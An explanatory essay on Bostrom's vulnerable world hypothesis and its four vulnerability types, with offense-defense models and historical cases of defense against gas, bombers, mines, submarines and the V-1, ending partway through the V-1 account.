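# Black-ball technologies and the limits of defense: the vulnerable world hypothesis type by type

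## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless people govern the world very differently than they do now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and sorted the technologies that could make it true into four types. He also argued that general protection against such technologies would require both much stronger policing within states and much stronger global governance. Supporters of d/acc, the defensive acceleration program launched by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, expect better defenses to provide much of that protection.

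Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, gray ones do moderate harm or mix good with bad, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. So far humanity seems to have drawn no black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. The closest cases do not fully fit the definition. European ships and weapons devastated the peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them. Some societies, perhaps including Easter Island's, may have ruined themselves by cutting down their forests, but they were small and local.

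### The exact claim

Loosely stated, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom claims that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes devastation "extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The claim therefore does not cover a world that stops developing technology or one that has changed its political order enough. Because he writes of a set of capabilities, several inventions that are harmless on their own could together satisfy the condition. He also uses "technology" in the broadest sense, to include ideologies, institutional designs and scientific ideas as well as machines.

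Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and describes three features of it. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Murder, for example, continues even in the best-run countries. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives are diverse. Many people and governments pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

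Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers individuals escaping the control of their own governments, and he treats both as matters of degree. He does not say how much change would be "sufficient", because that depends on the technology in question. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a defender could reply that any world that survived a very dangerous invention must have changed enough. But a world that kept roughly today's police and diplomacy, went on inventing to the end and came through undamaged would show the hypothesis to be false.

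Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 percent is some 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The fall in GDP would also be larger than any on record, since world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

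Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation below human extinction and uses a separate label, x-VWH, for a version about existential catastrophe. He chose the lower threshold because he is concerned with whether the consequences of staying in the default condition are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and they could be without extinction. A person who deeply distrusts government surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Someone who values national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. The lower threshold also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, so an argument that some technology could never kill everyone does not count against it.

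Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Bostrom and van der Merwe repeat both statements in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter essay for general readers. That seems about right, because there is little evidence either way. A long run of harmless draws is weak evidence against black balls that are rare or lie deep in the urn. Bostrom's illustrations, meanwhile, are mostly counterfactual. They make it plausible that the world could have been more dangerous, for instance if atomic bombs had been easy to build, but they leave open whether any comparable danger remains to be discovered.

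### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes"), a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, a few hundred people among billions would each destroy a city, acting alone.

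The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be for it to count as a civilizational vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom doubts that this would be a civilizational vulnerability. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, it would be one, because a single success would be enough.

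*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) modeled this situation before Bostrom's paper, using two main quantities: E, the number of actors who possess a civilization-ending technology, and P, the chance that any one of them triggers it. If the actors are independent, the chance that at least one of them triggers it is 1 − (1 − P)^E. If P is one in a million per year, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 63 percent with a million actors and about 95 percent with three million. P covers accidents as well as malice, so it is broader than Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. In this model, developing and readying defensive technology lowers E.

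In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), technology gives powerful actors, chiefly states, the ability to devastate civilization, and the default condition gives them incentives to use it. For example, if each of two hostile nuclear powers could destroy the other's whole arsenal in a single surprise attack, either might attack out of fear that the other was about to, even if both governments preferred peace.

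In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many actors have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. Suppose emissions from ordinary economic activity were going to heat the planet by 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. No single driver or electricity user could cause the disaster, but each would gain by continuing to emit.

In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"), a technology carries a hidden risk that makes accidental devastation the default result of discovering the technology. This requires neither ill will nor bad incentives. For example, a physics experiment might start a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, destroying the planet. The physicists would have calculated the risk beforehand but made a mistake. In reality, such calculations put the chance at practically nothing.

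The types differ in who has to do what for devastation to follow. With a Type-1 technology, a handful of very unusual people is enough, because almost anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Type-2a and Type-2b technologies make the harmful choice attractive to normal actors, a few strong ones in Type-2a and millions of weak ones in Type-2b. Bostrom notes that global warming would be no problem if only a small fraction of those able to drive a car did so. By contrast, a weapon that anyone could build would be a problem even if only one person in a million wanted to use it.

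Bostrom distinguishes Type-0 from Type-2a with a variation on the Manhattan Project. Suppose its scientists had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They might well have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Any resulting catastrophe would have been unintended, but rivalry would have caused it, so Bostrom classifies the case as Type-2a. A vulnerability counts as Type-0 only if the key actors would have proceeded even with perfect coordination, because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the harms. He suggests that a race to develop superintelligent AI could produce the Type-2a pattern, if a leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A treaty could in principle help in a Type-2a case, but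 not against a danger that nobody suspects.

### How a vulnerability ends

A vulnerability begins when the dangerous capability arrives, which in the easy-nukes case is when someone discovers a simple way to make nuclear weapons. It ends when a later technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when technology regresses so far that nobody can produce them. Regression may not be enough, since stockpiled bombs could outlast the industry that made them. If protection is impossible and technology does not regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

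Bostrom uses the word "stabilization" for cases where the danger remains but the world leaves the default condition in a way that prevents the catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about his paper depends on the difference between stabilizing the world and removing the danger. Defensive technology is meant to close vulnerabilities or keep them from opening, and if it always succeeded in time, the hypothesis would be false. Policing and governance are meant to keep the world safe even if the hypothesis is true.

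Bostrom lists four possible routes to safety. People could restrict technological development, change the distribution of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. The first route corresponds to the condition in his definition that technological development continues, and the other three each correspond to one feature of the default condition.

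Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He instead recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first or soon after. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers because it could make bomb material easier to produce. This advice does not fit his original urn metaphor, in which the color of each ball is a complete surprise, so he supposes that the balls have textures that give some clue to their color. Even then, he expects the policy mainly to buy time. It cannot solve a case in which destruction keeps its advantage over defense however far technology advances.

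Changing motives looks even weaker against Type-1. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by something like 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require, which could be anywhere from one to thousands. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of attackers helps only if the required number lies between half the old total and the old total. On a range of four orders of magnitude, that factor of two covers about 7.5 percent. The prospects are better for Type-2a, where a change of attitude in two or three governments could matter a great deal.

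That leaves policing, which acts on individuals and small groups, and global governance, which acts on states. Some cases would require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to police its laboratories and citizens would endanger all the others.

### Responses to a black ball

People debated these alternatives long before the urn metaphor. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing the article *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945) when he learned of the bombing of Nagasaki. He concluded that "Either war or civilization must end" and called for an international authority with the sole power to make the new weapons, though he feared that this proposal was Utopian. In the House of Lords on 28 November, he asked more generally whether a scientific society could continue to exist at all (Hansard, 1945, the record of the British Parliament). A topic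 page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists this speech as an early expression of Bostrom's hypothesis but describes the earlier versions as not precisely defined.

Two other speakers in that debate, the Earl of Perth and Viscount Maugham, did not want to wait for the abolition of war. They wanted deterrence under international control, backed by the threat of reprisal, rather than the governance Russell wanted. Perth told the House that "The antidote to the atomic bomb is the atomic bomb", and Maugham wanted trustees to hold a stock of bombs for use against any aggressor.

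Five kinds of response recur in arguments about black balls, and each acts at a different point. Blocking stops the harm after the attacker has acted, as a vaccine or an air filter does. Deterrence threatens punishment, so it depends on an attacker who cares about being punished. Bostrom considers it inadequate against the apocalyptic residual even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. Removing the reward reduces what an actor stands to gain. Cheap clean energy would do this for burning coal, and missile submarines that survive a surprise attack do it for a first strike. The submarines also deter, since they can fire back. Survival measures such as food reserves and refuges limit the losses once a disaster happens. They may keep it under the 15 percent line, or they may only ensure that someone is left to rebuild after the world has crossed it. Preventive policing stops an attack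 before it happens, so the police must know who is preparing one.

Only the last of these, in its strong form, requires the world to leave the default condition, so it matters a great deal whether blocking is feasible. In a statement reproduced in Hansard (1945) under 15 November, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that "there can be no adequate military defence" against the new means of destruction. More than seventy years later, Bostrom still allows that protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

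## What decides whether a defense can hold?

A known defense can still fail because attackers outspend the defenders or get around it, or because nobody builds it in time. Scholars of war discuss part of this problem as the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending with a given set of technologies. The earliest scholars used the idea to mean the ease of conquering territory by defeating an army, and later writers have applied it to missiles, software and terrorism.

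### Why one number misleads

The usual measure of the offense-defense balance is a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, the balance is 3:1.

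The offense-defense balance can vary with how much the defender spends, so it isn't a fixed property of a weapon or an era. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that if an attacker always needed three times the defender's spending, $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million, and $3 billion just enough to overcome $1 billion. There is no general reason to expect this. Glaser and Kaufmann allow for the variation by defining the balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend for victory to what a particular defender has spent. But a ratio "for victory" treats success as all or nothing, although an attack on a power grid, for example, can succeed by degrees.

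The balance between offense and defense also depends on who is attacking what. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton analyzed the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program. She concluded that the balance depends on how capable the organizations on each side are, and that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks. Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) includes geographical and human factors in the balance as well as technological ones. On AI, *Deception and Detection* argues that automation helps cyber defenders more than attackers, while *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that the domain is too varied for a single answer.

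A shift toward offense does not always mean more harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when neither offense nor defense has a large advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and any war is large. They do somewhat better when offense is so strong that wars are frequent but short and do little damage. This last result would not carry over to black balls, since even a short war fought with one could devastate civilization.

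Finally, Glaser and Kaufmann distinguish an advantage from moving first from an advantage in cost. The distinction is essential for Type-2a vulnerabilities, because two nuclear powers might each find it ruinously expensive to overcome an alerted opponent and still be tempted by a surprise attack.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attacker and defender increase their spending in the same proportion. In the two cases they model in detail, this growth first helps the attacker and later the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

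In an invasion, the defender has to guard a front with several points where the attacker might break through. It does not know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker needs some multiple of the defender's local strength to get through. Suppose there are ten points and the required ratio is two to one, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustration, and call the most troops that can fight at one point one unit. If each side has one unit, the attacker faces only a tenth of a unit where it strikes, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, the attacker can strike at two points, and 1.2 get through. With four each, only 0.8 get through, and with five each none do, because the defender now has half a unit everywhere and the attacker cannot bring more than one unit to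 any point.

The other case is a search for software flaws. An attacker wants "zero days", flaws that the defender has not yet found and repaired. Suppose a program contains N flaws and each side finds flaws at random, in proportion to its effort. If the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

zero days, as long as neither side has found them all. With ten flaws in total, equal efforts that find one each leave the attacker with 0.9 on average. Equal efforts that find five each leave 2.5, and when both sides can find nine the figure is 0.9 again. At ten it is zero.

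In both cases the attacker initially exploits gaps, and the gaps disappear once the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Fully covering a point must defeat an attack there. The defender must have enough resources to fully cover every point. At some lower level of investment, there must be gaps worth exploiting. And the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at even one point, but fail if it fails at every point.

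This is somewhat encouraging for defenders, because a losing defense may only be unfinished. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border and might have been far more effective with more money. But their models are idealized, and the curves are not based on data. The mechanism survives when they relax several assumptions in an appendix, but in the software model, defenders can reach full coverage only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

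Missile defense probably breaks the pattern. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, the defender fires D interceptors spread evenly among them, each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and a missile that survives hits with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose every missile that isn't intercepted hits the ship (Q = 1) and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target (P = 0.8). With 20 interceptors against 10 missiles, the expected number of hits is 0.4. With 2,000 against 1,000, it is 40, although the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. Defenders could avoid this increase only by filling the air so densely that nothing could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that they could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think saturation is somewhat more plausible for swarms of defensive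 drones, which can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers in turn. They leave pathogens and terrorism, the cases closest to Type-1, for future work.

### When damage adds up and when one success is enough

How good a defense has to be depends on what a single failure costs. Suppose attackers make n attempts and the defense stops a share p of them, so that the leak rate is 1 − p. Where damage adds up, as it does with bombs that each destroy one city, the expected loss is

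n × (1 − p) × d,

with d standing for the damage per success. Take 8,000 attempts, each of which would kill 500,000 people. Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths corresponds to 2,400 successes, so a defense that stopped three attempts in four would keep the toll at a billion, under the line. That would still be the worst event in history, and the economic collapse might satisfy the other half of his definition. But a fairly poor defense would have made a real difference, and each improvement would save more lives.

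Where one success is enough to devastate civilization, the chance of escape is the chance that every attempt fails:

p^n.

If a defense has a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each of 8,000 independent attempts, the chance that it stops them all is 0.9999^8,000, or about 45 percent. On average fewer than one attempt gets through, but if one success is enough to devastate the world, devastation is still more likely than not. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, the defense could let through no more than about one attempt in 800,000. If 8,000 attempts came every year at the original leak rate, the chance of lasting a decade would be about one in 3,000.

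When the leak rate is small, the chance of stopping every attempt, p^n, depends almost entirely on the number of attempts multiplied by the leak rate. Cutting attempts by a factor of ten therefore has about the same effect as cutting the leak rate by a factor of ten. This matters for the dispute between Bostrom and the advocates of defense because policing and deterrence reduce attempts, while filters and vaccines reduce leaks, and neither approach has to be perfect if the other also lowers the risk.

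The model of many independent actors in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* has the same form. If each of E actors has a yearly chance P of ending a civilization, the civilization's chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and its median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years. With a million actors and a one-in-a-billion yearly chance for each, the median is about 700 years. A defense that stopped 99 percent of the attacks would raise it to about 70,000 years.

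The formula p^n assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, though the expected loss in the additive case does not. If a leak rate of 0.01 percent meant a 0.01 percent chance that the whole defense has a hidden flaw, all 8,000 attempts would succeed or fail together, and the chance of stopping them all would be 99.99 percent. Attackers who learn from earlier failures lower the chance of stopping every attempt, because their later attempts get through more often. An interception rate measured in tests gives little evidence about either possibility.

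### What interception costs

Defenders also have to keep paying. The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender must spend to counter one more unit of attack, divided by what that unit costs the attacker. Unlike Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, it covers the next missile rather than the whole force, and it puts the defender's cost on top, so a high ratio favors the attacker. If the ratio stays above one between rivals of similar wealth, the attacker can win by building more.

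The missile formula shows how quickly this can happen. Keep the interceptors 80 percent reliable and suppose the defender wants to hold expected hits at 0.4 however many missiles arrive:

| Attacking missiles | Interceptors per missile | Interceptors in total | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4 |

If an attacker goes from 10 missiles to 50, the defender needs 130 more interceptors, or 3.25 per added missile. Going from 50 to 250 raises that to 4.25 per added missile. If an interceptor and a missile have the same price, these are also the cost-exchange ratios. To break even in the second step, the defender would need interceptors at less than a quarter of the missile's price.

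A defense with a bad cost ratio can still be worthwhile because, as Slayton argues about cyber operations, the value of what is at stake counts as well as the cost. A rich society could sensibly spend a thousand dollars to cancel each dollar spent by a few hundred isolated attackers, but not each dollar spent by another great power. Against individuals, the larger expense is usually coverage, since the defender has to protect every place that someone might attack and pay for it even in years when nobody does.

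### Properties that favor defense

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, studied the related question of whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on whether a workable protection exists and how hard it is to distribute. Together with the formulas above, their comparisons suggest six properties to look for in a dangerous technology.

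- Warning time. Defenders can respond only to an attack they can detect, and only if detection comes early enough for the response to matter. A slow or visible preparation also gives the police a chance to reduce the number of attempts.
- Scarce ingredients. These limit how many people can try. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that access to materials was a main obstacle to nuclear terrorism, whereas the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research. Skill is a scarce ingredient too, but a government cannot lock it in a vault, and better tools may make it less necessary.
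- Few targets. Shevlane and Dafoe note that drones have disrupted airports and struck oil facilities, partly because a drone can aim at many points and reach each by many routes. Nobody can simply block its path.
- Damage that does not spread. If each success does limited harm, losses add up and a partial defense helps in proportion. A contagious agent can move the case to the formula in which one success is enough.
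- Cheap interception. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and the repair removes the flaw completely. By contrast, a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and found no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys.
- Full deployment. The owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once, and many programs update themselves. Changing locks, or persuading a population to accept a vaccine, requires action by a great many people, and those who do not act remain a gap.

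Strength in one property cannot always make up for weakness in another. Doctors can detect HIV, and it spreads slowly compared with respiratory diseases, but there is still no vaccine. The properties can also change over a technology's life, as when scarce ingredients become common, so the timing of a defense can matter as much as its quality.

### Will the defense arrive in time?

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos anticipated the objection that no dangerous technology could go without a defense for thousands of years. He gave several reasons why a defense might never come. One is that it might be impossible in principle. Every known organism adjusts the activity of its genes to its environment, for example, so if a weapon exploited this responsiveness, nobody could protect people by removing the responsiveness. More often, he expects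 each defense to work but to be irrelevant to the next attack. If living things are open to a million different attacks and a defense against each takes a year to develop, the vulnerable period lasts a million years. Influenza A shows how many variants are possible. Its genome of about 14,000 units has some 880 million variants that differ from it in just two places, although only a small fraction of them would behave differently.

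Sotos's other reasons concern defenses that exist but come too late. Unless people are vaccinated beforehand, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, and manufacture and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the agent has taken hold. Somebody also has to decide to begin, correctly and quickly, and an attacker could target that decision. Letting every person hold the countermeasures and choose when to use them would remove this bottleneck, but he thinks it would require more trust in the population than any government has yet shown, which is a difficulty for d/acc as well as for governments.

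Sotos calls these considerations speculative, and his formula does not test them. E already accounts for defenses, so the formula shows what follows if defenses fail but gives no evidence that they will. His proxy for a future E is also high, because it counts the roughly 180,000 people who had written at least five articles on genetic techniques in eight years, and he acknowledges that far fewer actually engineer organisms. The model holds E and P constant and ignores near misses, though a failed attack would presumably lead people to spend more on protection.

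The weakest step in the argument is the million-year figure, which assumes that each attack needs its own defense. Clean indoor air or a good mask works against many airborne agents, including ones nobody has identified, and a few defenses of that kind could cover a large part of the list. The argument is much stronger when the defense is a vaccine, because vaccines usually have to be tailored to particular agents. Its strength therefore depends largely on whether broad defenses exist for a given class of attack.

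Clancy offers a reason for optimism that does not depend on any particular defense. He observes that new technology is usually expensive and requires many specialists, so large organizations get it first. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project employed about one worker in a thousand, and no non-state group has ever built a nuclear weapon. People who want mass destruction are few and, unlike vaccine makers, cannot recruit openly.

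His model turns this into a ratio. Suppose the stock of technological capabilities grows at a yearly rate g, a share s of them is useful for defense and a share o for offense. Large organizations have every capability at once and only defend. Small groups get the same capabilities T years later and are the only attackers. The ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is then

(s / o) × (1 + g)^T.

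Faster science helps defenders, whatever the values of s and o, because more progress happens during their head start of T years. With a head start of 20 years, growth of 2 percent a year multiplies s/o by about 1.49, and growth of 3 percent by about 1.81.

The most important assumption is the lag, T. If it fell from 20 years to 5, the multiplier at 3 percent growth would be 1.16, lower than at 2 percent growth with a 20-year lag. Clancy considers a case in which AI gives small groups immediate access to a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise wait for. The ratio becomes (s/o) / [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T] (his printed formula has 1 in place of the first x). If x is one half, moving from 2 to 3 percent growth improves the ratio by about 8 percent instead of 22, and if x is 1, it gives no improvement. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim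 and Brown (2023) write that large investors in AI tend to reach new capabilities first, which gives them time to prepare defenses. But they also note that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, and that a developer who publishes a trained model's parameters gives up the lead at once. They add that biotechnology may favor offense so heavily that having better models would not be enough for defense.

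The model also covers only attackers who are weaker than the defenders, so it applies to Type-1 but not to Type-2a, where the strongest states are the ones that might attack. Even for Type-1, a better ratio of defenses to attacks doesn't guarantee safety, because faster growth also increases the absolute number of offensive capabilities held by small actors. If one successful attack is enough to cause catastrophe, safety depends on whether any of those capabilities lacks a defense. A world with twice as many defenses per attack could still have more attacks without a defense than before.

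Clancy's estimates of the benefit are modest. He assumes that an extra year's worth of science would cut the yearly danger from engineered pandemics by 0.26 percent, in line with the usual effect of science on mortality. It would have to cut that danger by about 2 percent to lower the risk of extinction on balance, because faster science also makes the dangerous period begin a year sooner. He thinks 0.26 percent is arguably a lower bound, since researchers respond strongly to crises. For example, about 5 percent of new scientific papers after May 2020 dealt with Covid-19. In a forecasting tournament on existential risk, the specialists' median answers imply that, without transformative AI, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1 percent of humanity will fall from 0.41 percent in 2030–2050 to 0.13 percent later in the century. For the generalists with strong forecasting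 records, the fall is only from 0.06 to 0.05 percent. Clancy does not know how much of either decline the forecasters attribute to better defenses.

Sotos's delays can be added to Clancy's formula, which assumes that large organizations can use a capability as soon as it exists. If they instead need D years to turn it into a working defense and get it to everyone, the exponent T becomes T − D. Faster science then helps the defenders as long as D is shorter than T, the time the technology takes to reach small groups. If D is longer, the exponent is negative and faster science makes the ratio worse. For software that updates itself, D can be weeks. For a pathogen that nobody has seen, vaccine makers cannot start on a tailored vaccine until they have the agent, so the head start is useful mainly for defenses that people can install without knowing which pathogen is coming.

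## When has defense neutralized a new weapon?

Between 1914 and 1945, industrial states faced several new weapons that at first seemed unstoppable, and in most of the famous cases they found an effective defense. Supporters of defense can fairly cite this record, because the attackers were capable and kept adapting their methods. But some defenses took much longer to develop than others, and some of the weapons killed tens of thousands of people before they were countered.

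### Poison gas

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Soldiers choked or fled, and a gap several kilometers wide opened in the front, but the Germans had too few reserves to exploit it. By 3 May the British army was issuing pads of cotton wool wrapped in muslin to breathe through. Chlorine was a common industrial chemical, which made the chemists' early work easier. By the summer, soldiers had flannel hoods soaked in neutralizing chemicals.

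In December 1915 the Germans attacked the British with phosgene, which is deadlier than chlorine and harder to notice. British hoods already gave some protection against it. The attack killed about 120 men, but the line held. In late 1916, about eighteen months after the first chlorine attack, the British introduced the small box respirator, a face mask joined by a hose to a canister of absorbent material. It protected soldiers reliably against both gases.

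In July 1917 the Germans introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin and so harms even people wearing masks. It caused most of Britain's gas casualties, though only a few percent of its victims died. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the whole war, more than half of them in the Russian army, which was slower to give its men masks. Where masks were poor, gas could still help break a front, as it did against Italian troops at Caporetto in October 1917.

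### The bomber

In November 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "The bomber will always get through". At the time, new bombers could outrun many fighters. Within a few years fighters were again much faster than bombers, and in February 1935 British scientists showed that they could detect an aircraft by the radio waves it reflected. By 1938 the Royal Air Force was operating a chain of coastal radar stations with a range of about 100 miles. Telephone lines connected the stations and a network of human observers to control rooms, which directed fighters toward each raid so that they did not have to use fuel on constant patrols.

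In the Battle of Britain, between July and October 1940, Germany lost 1,977 aircraft and Britain lost 1,744. Many bombers still reached their targets, so Baldwin was largely right in a literal sense. The defense worked by attrition. If a bomber force loses a tenth of its aircraft on every raid, nine in ten get through each time, but less than half of the original force is left after seven raids. This works only against an attacker who has to reuse the same aircraft and crews.

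The system was much weaker at night, when pilots could rarely find a bomber even with directions from the ground. Fighters that carried their own radar came into wide use only in early 1941, and by the time Germany ended its main bombing campaign that May, the raids had killed more than 40,000 civilians. Three years later German bombers attacked London again at night. Air Chief Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the air defenses by then, reports in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948) that the bombers navigated badly, suffered heavy losses and achieved very little.

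### Magnetic mines

A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when a steel ship's magnetic field passes over it. The usual method of sweeping cut the cables of floating mines, so it was useless against mines on the seabed. Germany began laying magnetic mines in British waters soon after war began in September 1939. Mines of all kinds sank about 30,000 tons of shipping that month and 121,000 tons in November.

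In late November a German aircraft dropped a mine on mudflats at Shoeburyness, near the mouth of the Thames, where the falling tide exposed it. A naval team took it apart and learned how the trigger worked. The navy then protected ships by degaussing, passing electric current through cables to cancel most of a ship's magnetic field. It also sent out wooden vessels that towed electrified cables to set the mines off. Monthly losses to mines fell to 77,000 tons in January 1940 and 20,000 in April, then rose to 86,000 in June, after the Germans had occupied the opposite coast. These figures do not separate magnetic mines from others. Later in the war the Germans added mines that responded to sound and to water pressure, so the navy had to keep finding new defenses.

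The British had laid magnetic mines in 1918, so they knew the principle. They still needed a German mine to examine, because sweepers had to imitate the particular change in the magnetic field that set off its trigger.

### Submarines

The contest between German submarines and Atlantic convoys took much longer. In December 1942, 20 submarines attacked a convoy of 50 merchant ships and sank 13, losing one submarine. In May 1943, 25 submarines pursued a convoy of 37 ships and sank none, losing three submarines by the usual count. Those two convoys are extreme cases, but the totals changed as well. During May the Allies destroyed about 43 submarines and lost 58 ships. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the German commander, then withdrew his submarines from the main North Atlantic routes.

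Historians disagree about how much each innovation contributed. Long-range aircraft and small aircraft carriers covered the middle of the ocean, where submarines had operated safely on the surface. There were also more escort ships, with better-trained crews. Aircraft used a new short-wavelength radar that German receivers could not pick up, so submarines had no warning of an attack.

Codebreakers had been reading many German naval messages since 1941, and the Admiralty used them to steer convoys away from danger. But the submarine fleet adopted a more complex cipher machine in February 1942, and the codebreakers could not read its messages again until December. Meanwhile, the Germans were reading the cipher that the Allies used to direct convoys. A captured device can also help an attacker who has time to use it. The Germans took a short-wavelength radar set from a bomber that crashed near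 Rotterdam in February 1943, but they did not have a suitable receiver in service until the autumn.

The Allies took almost four years to defeat the submarines in the North Atlantic, and the submarines sank more than 2,500 merchant ships in the whole war. Britain survived because American and British shipyards eventually built ships faster than the submarines could sink them.

### The V-1

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with an explosive warhead, which the Germans launched from northern France toward London. The British learned about it in 1943 and began planning a defense that December. The first response was to bomb the launching sites. HyperWar's *Summary of Anglo-American Air Effort against Suspected Flying-Bomb and Rocket Installations*, a table from the British official history, lists 31,619 tons of bombs dropped up to 12 June 1944. Nearly three quarters of that fell on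 an early type of site that the Germans largely replaced with simpler, better hidden ones. The Allies had found 66 of the new sites but had attacked them only once, without success.

The bombing probably did delay the German attack. Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of countermeasures, said that German launching units had already been waiting on the French coast in January, according to a wartime press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. If they had attacked then, winter weather could have grounded fighters and balloons for days.

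The first V-1s reached England on 13 June 1944, and from 15 June the Germans launched about a hundred a day. Hill had fighters over the Channel and the coast, guns on the hills south of London, and balloons trailing steel cables behind the guns. The guns did badly at first. The Air Ministry had told him to expect the bombs at 6,000 feet or higher, but they flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for light guns and too low and fast for the heavy mobile ones. Fighters had about five minutes to catch a bomb between the coast and the gun belt. Pilots chasing bombs strayed into the guns' field of fire, and Hill saw the two services start to distrust each other.

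On 13 July Hill decided to move the whole gun belt to the coast. Radar worked better there, and gunners could use shells with proximity fuzes, which use a small radio set to detonate the shell near its target. Over land these shells were too dangerous to the people below. Improved American radar and electrical predictors, which calculated where to aim, were also reaching the batteries. About 23,000 people moved with the guns, and the heavy guns were firing from their new positions by dawn on 17 July. Hill gave the order without consulting the Air Staff because he feared that a decision from above would come too late, the kind of delay that Sotos warned about. The Air Staff reprimanded him for it.

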